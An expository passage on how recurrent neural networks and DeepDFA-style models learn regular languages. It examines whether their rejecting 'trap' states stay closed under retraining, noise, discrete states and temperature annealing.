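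Sun and colleagues then rounded the network's five state neurons to 0 or 1 and followed its transitions. They found six states, including the accepting one, and from each state an input of 0 or 1 led to one of the same six. They describe these states as forming a closed loop, but any complete search of a finite machine ends with a set that no input can leave, whether or not the machine has a closed trap. A closed trap requires a smaller set that no input can leave and that contains only rejecting states.

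Retraining corrects the errors that a search finds, and the one-unit network shows why others may remain. Write its map for a as

F_a(s) = g(40s − c).

The leaky network has c = 4. Suppose that each round of retraining raises c just far enough for the network to reject the string it had wrongly accepted:

| c | When the network leaks if a's follow "bb" |
|---|---|
| 4 | at the first a |
| 9 | at the second |
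| 9.4 | at the third |
| 9.49 | at the fourth |
| 10 | never |

The region closes only when c exceeds about 9.498. Every round before that fixes the known error but leaves a slightly slower leak, which would show up in a test on slightly longer strings. At c = 10 the interval from 0 to 0.21 is closed, and the network recognises the language exactly at every length, although the map for b hasn't changed.

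Real training may do better than this sequence suggests. Its target on "bba" is 0, so it keeps adjusting the weights after the output falls below 0.5 and the answer is right. In this example, this would probably push c past 9.498 without further rounds. But in a larger network, many weights affect several transitions at once, so closing one exit may open another.

### Noise during training

The networks that Oliva and Lago-Fernández wanted to test were not the LSTMs but simple recurrent networks with noise in their neurons. The rule for the next state was

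h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + h_(t−1) ∘ X + b).

Here x_t encodes the input symbol, W and U are weights, b is a bias, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of X are random numbers with mean 0 and, in most experiments, standard deviation 1. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

The noise changes a neuron's output less when that output is already close to −1 or 1. If a neuron's total input is 0, a disturbance of 1 changes its output from 0 to 0.76. If the total input is 4, a disturbance of −1 changes the output only from 0.9993 to 0.9951. Training with noise therefore favours weights that keep the active neurons close to −1 or 1. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also penalised large weights, which pulls unneeded neurons towards 0. They multiplied the noise by each neuron's previous value so that it wouldn't disturb neurons that were already at 0.

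Only four of the 20 neurons in a network trained on Tomita 3 remained active. The network's states formed eight tight clusters, and each symbol took all the states in a cluster to the same next cluster. After merging equivalent clusters, Oliva and Lago-Fernández obtained the minimal five-state automaton for the language. Two of the eight clusters make up the trap. Only the $ marker leads out of them, as intended, because $ starts a new string.

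Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained 20 of these networks for each language and ran each on 100 strings of a million symbols. The networks stayed 100 per cent accurate throughout. For Tomita 3, that amounts to about two billion steps inside the trap. The networks also succeeded on the language "begins with b and ends with a", which requires a network to remember the first symbol until the end. The LSTM failed much earlier on that language than on Tomita 3.

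Training backpropagated errors through only 25 steps at a time, yet the networks retained the first symbol for a million steps. This is possible because they had a target at every symbol, so they only had to learn to carry the current state forward by one symbol, not to connect an answer with an event a million steps earlier.

In a second test, Oliva and Lago-Fernández disturbed the states directly. They started the network in a cluster, added random noise of three sizes, and fed it further symbols. They did this for every cluster and every string of five symbols. On average, the disturbed states returned almost exactly to the cluster centres within a few steps, even when the noise had pushed some neurons outside the range tanh can produce.

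This is close to what a proof of closure needs. If every state within some distance of either trap cluster is still within that distance of one of them after reading a or b, the trap is closed for strings of any length. But a sample of disturbed states and an average distance can't establish this for every such state. Reachability analysis could, and it should be fairly easy with four active neurons.

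Noise stabilises wrong transitions as well as right ones. If some symbol takes the trap cluster to an accepting cluster, training under noise can make that wrong transition happen every time. In these networks the transitions were right, and the evidence is the extracted automaton and the tests on long strings. It is also unclear how much of the success is due to noise, because the published comparison on long strings is between a simple network with noise and an LSTM without it. Noise can also make training harder, and in some tests Oliva and Lago-Fernández got better results when they started without noise and increased it gradually.

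### Limiting the network to a finite set of states

A network with finitely many separate states can't drift slowly from one to another, but a wrong transition can still lead out of its trap state. For example, if one arrow in the three-state automaton for "no bb" is redirected so that an a leads from the trap back to the start, the machine is still stable, but it accepts "bba" every time. The rounded palindrome network of 1993 had the same fault.

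A finite set of states does make leaks much easier to search for. The continuous neuron of the earlier sections can leak after thousands of repetitions of one symbol. In an automaton with n states and no stack, if any continuation leads from a rejecting state to acceptance, then one with fewer than n symbols does. A program can find it by following the transitions between states, and an automaton with 30 states and three symbols has only 90 of them.

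Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, built this restriction into the network itself. Between input symbols, a random mechanism moves the network among a finite set of learned states. They tested the method on regular languages, balanced parentheses, palindromes, and practical tasks such as sentiment analysis. They report that it makes automata easier to extract and networks easier to interpret and explain, and that it pushes networks to behave more like automata with an external memory. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) report the same benefits in a later version of the work, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*.

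None of these benefits guarantees a closed trap. The trained network may still have a rejecting state that it can leave, and if it has an external memory, the trap's transitions must be correct for every possible memory reading.

The networks of Mali and colleagues directly succeed the 1993 design. Each state neuron outputs exactly 0 or 1, and each action is a push, a pop or nothing, so the stack holds only whole symbols. This removes the leftovers that caused three false rejections in the 1993 test. It doesn't remove the kind of leak Sun and colleagues found after rounding, because their network's states and stack were already discrete.

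Discrete neurons are also hard to train, since a small change in a weight usually leaves their output unchanged. Mali and colleagues trained on short strings before long ones, added noise to the weights, and made the network repeat its prediction several times at each symbol. They report that the network still needed built-in rules about languages with two kinds of brackets, both to learn them and to handle longer strings. Such rules shortened training by about a factor of ten on the context-free languages they tested.

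### A network in the form of an automaton

Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, went further and gave the network the structure of an automaton from the start. Its state is a list of probabilities, one for each possible automaton state. Each symbol has a table T of transition probabilities, and the network updates its state by

h_t = h_(t−1) T[x_t].

At the end of the string, the network adds up the probabilities of the states, each weighted by how strongly that state accepts. Training adjusts a score for every possible transition, and the probability of a transition is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is called the temperature. Lowering the temperature shifts probability to the transition with the highest score, and at zero the network is an ordinary automaton.

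At any temperature above zero, every transition keeps some probability, so such a network has no closed trap. Suppose it has ten states, and the trap's transition back to itself scores 5 points more than each of the other nine:

| Temperature | Chance of leaving the trap at each symbol | Chance of no exit in 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 96% |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 8 billion | almost 100% |
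| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Umili and Capobianco start at a temperature of 1 and multiply it by 0.999 after each epoch. They train for at most 200 epochs, so the temperature never falls below about 0.82 during training. They then read the finished automaton at a temperature of 0.00001. The trap closes only at this last step, and only if the highest-scoring transition is the right one for every symbol.

That step may produce an automaton that behaves differently from the trained network. Umili and Capobianco report that the two already had the same accuracy at temperatures around 0.8. They also mention an earlier method that adds a penalty to an ordinary recurrent network's training error unless one entry of the network's state is near 1 and the rest are near 0. Both methods aim to make the final rounding harmless, but neither requires a particular state to have no exit.

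*DeepDFA* learned from end labels alone, on strings of up to 30 symbols. It classified test strings of 90 symbols perfectly for all seven Tomita languages, and the automata had the correct number of states. Five of these languages have a trap. These tests would probably have exposed a wrong transition out of the trap, because it would take effect within a few symbols in such small automata. For example, if reading an a led out of the trap for "no bb", the automaton would accept about three quarters of long random strings, nearly all of which are illegal.

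Umili and Capobianco also tested randomly generated automata with 10 to 30 states. The test strings had 90 symbols, or 150 for the largest automata. Average accuracy over the best five of ten runs was at least 99.9 per cent for every size. These results are weak evidence about traps, because most of the automata probably had none. The generation method allows only the last state to lead back to itself on every symbol. This happens in one in a hundred automata with ten states and two symbols, and half of those states accept. Larger groups of rejecting states without an exit are possible but uncommon.

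The method needs more states than the target has. For a random automaton with 20 states, it worked best when the network had at least 70. The extra states give training more freedom, but they also allow a delayed leak, since a chain of 30 rejecting states could lead back to acceptance after 30 symbols. Such an automaton could fit every training string and fail on longer ones. Minimisation would not remove the chain, so if the minimised automaton has about as many states as the target, that is some evidence that no such chain exists.

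Wrong labels are especially harmful to a trap. If one training string containing "bb" is labelled "legal", no automaton with a correct trap can match all the labels. For comparison, Umili and Capobianco used an exact solver, which must match every label. When they reversed 1 per cent of the labels, the solver ran out of memory on five of the seven Tomita languages. For the other two, which need three and two states, it produced automata with 10 and 12.

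*DeepDFA* can tolerate an occasional wrong label, and it still learned all seven languages perfectly. On the random automata, its average accuracy was between 93.6 and 99.6 per cent, this time over all ten runs. When the targets had ten states and three symbols, the learned automata had 37 states on average. In a further test it tolerated up to 15 per cent wrong labels, but that test used Tomita 5, a language without a trap.

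### Fixing the trap's transitions

A designer who knows that a language has a trap can build it in. In a network like *DeepDFA*, the designer would reserve one rejecting state, make all its transitions lead back to itself, and exclude these values from training. Training would then determine only when the network enters the trap. Umili and Capobianco don't do this; they train all the transitions. The rules that Mali and colleagues insert into their networks, or Omlin and Giles's construction, could serve the same purpose if later training doesn't change the weights that keep the trap closed.

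A reserved trap closes the rejecting region at every temperature, but it may make training harder. Suppose an untrained network with ten states spreads its transitions evenly. At each symbol, a tenth of the remaining probability enters the trap and can't return. After 30 symbols only 4 per cent is left outside, so the network rejects almost every string of that length. Training might have to start with short strings, or with scores that make the trap hard to enter.

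A network trained with its trap state closed would permanently reject any string that enters a false trap, as a trap-state monitor does. But a monitor added after training acts on a network that may have relied on escaping from its false traps. If the trap is closed from the start, a legal string that enters it counts as an error during training, and the gradient lowers the probability of the transition that led there.
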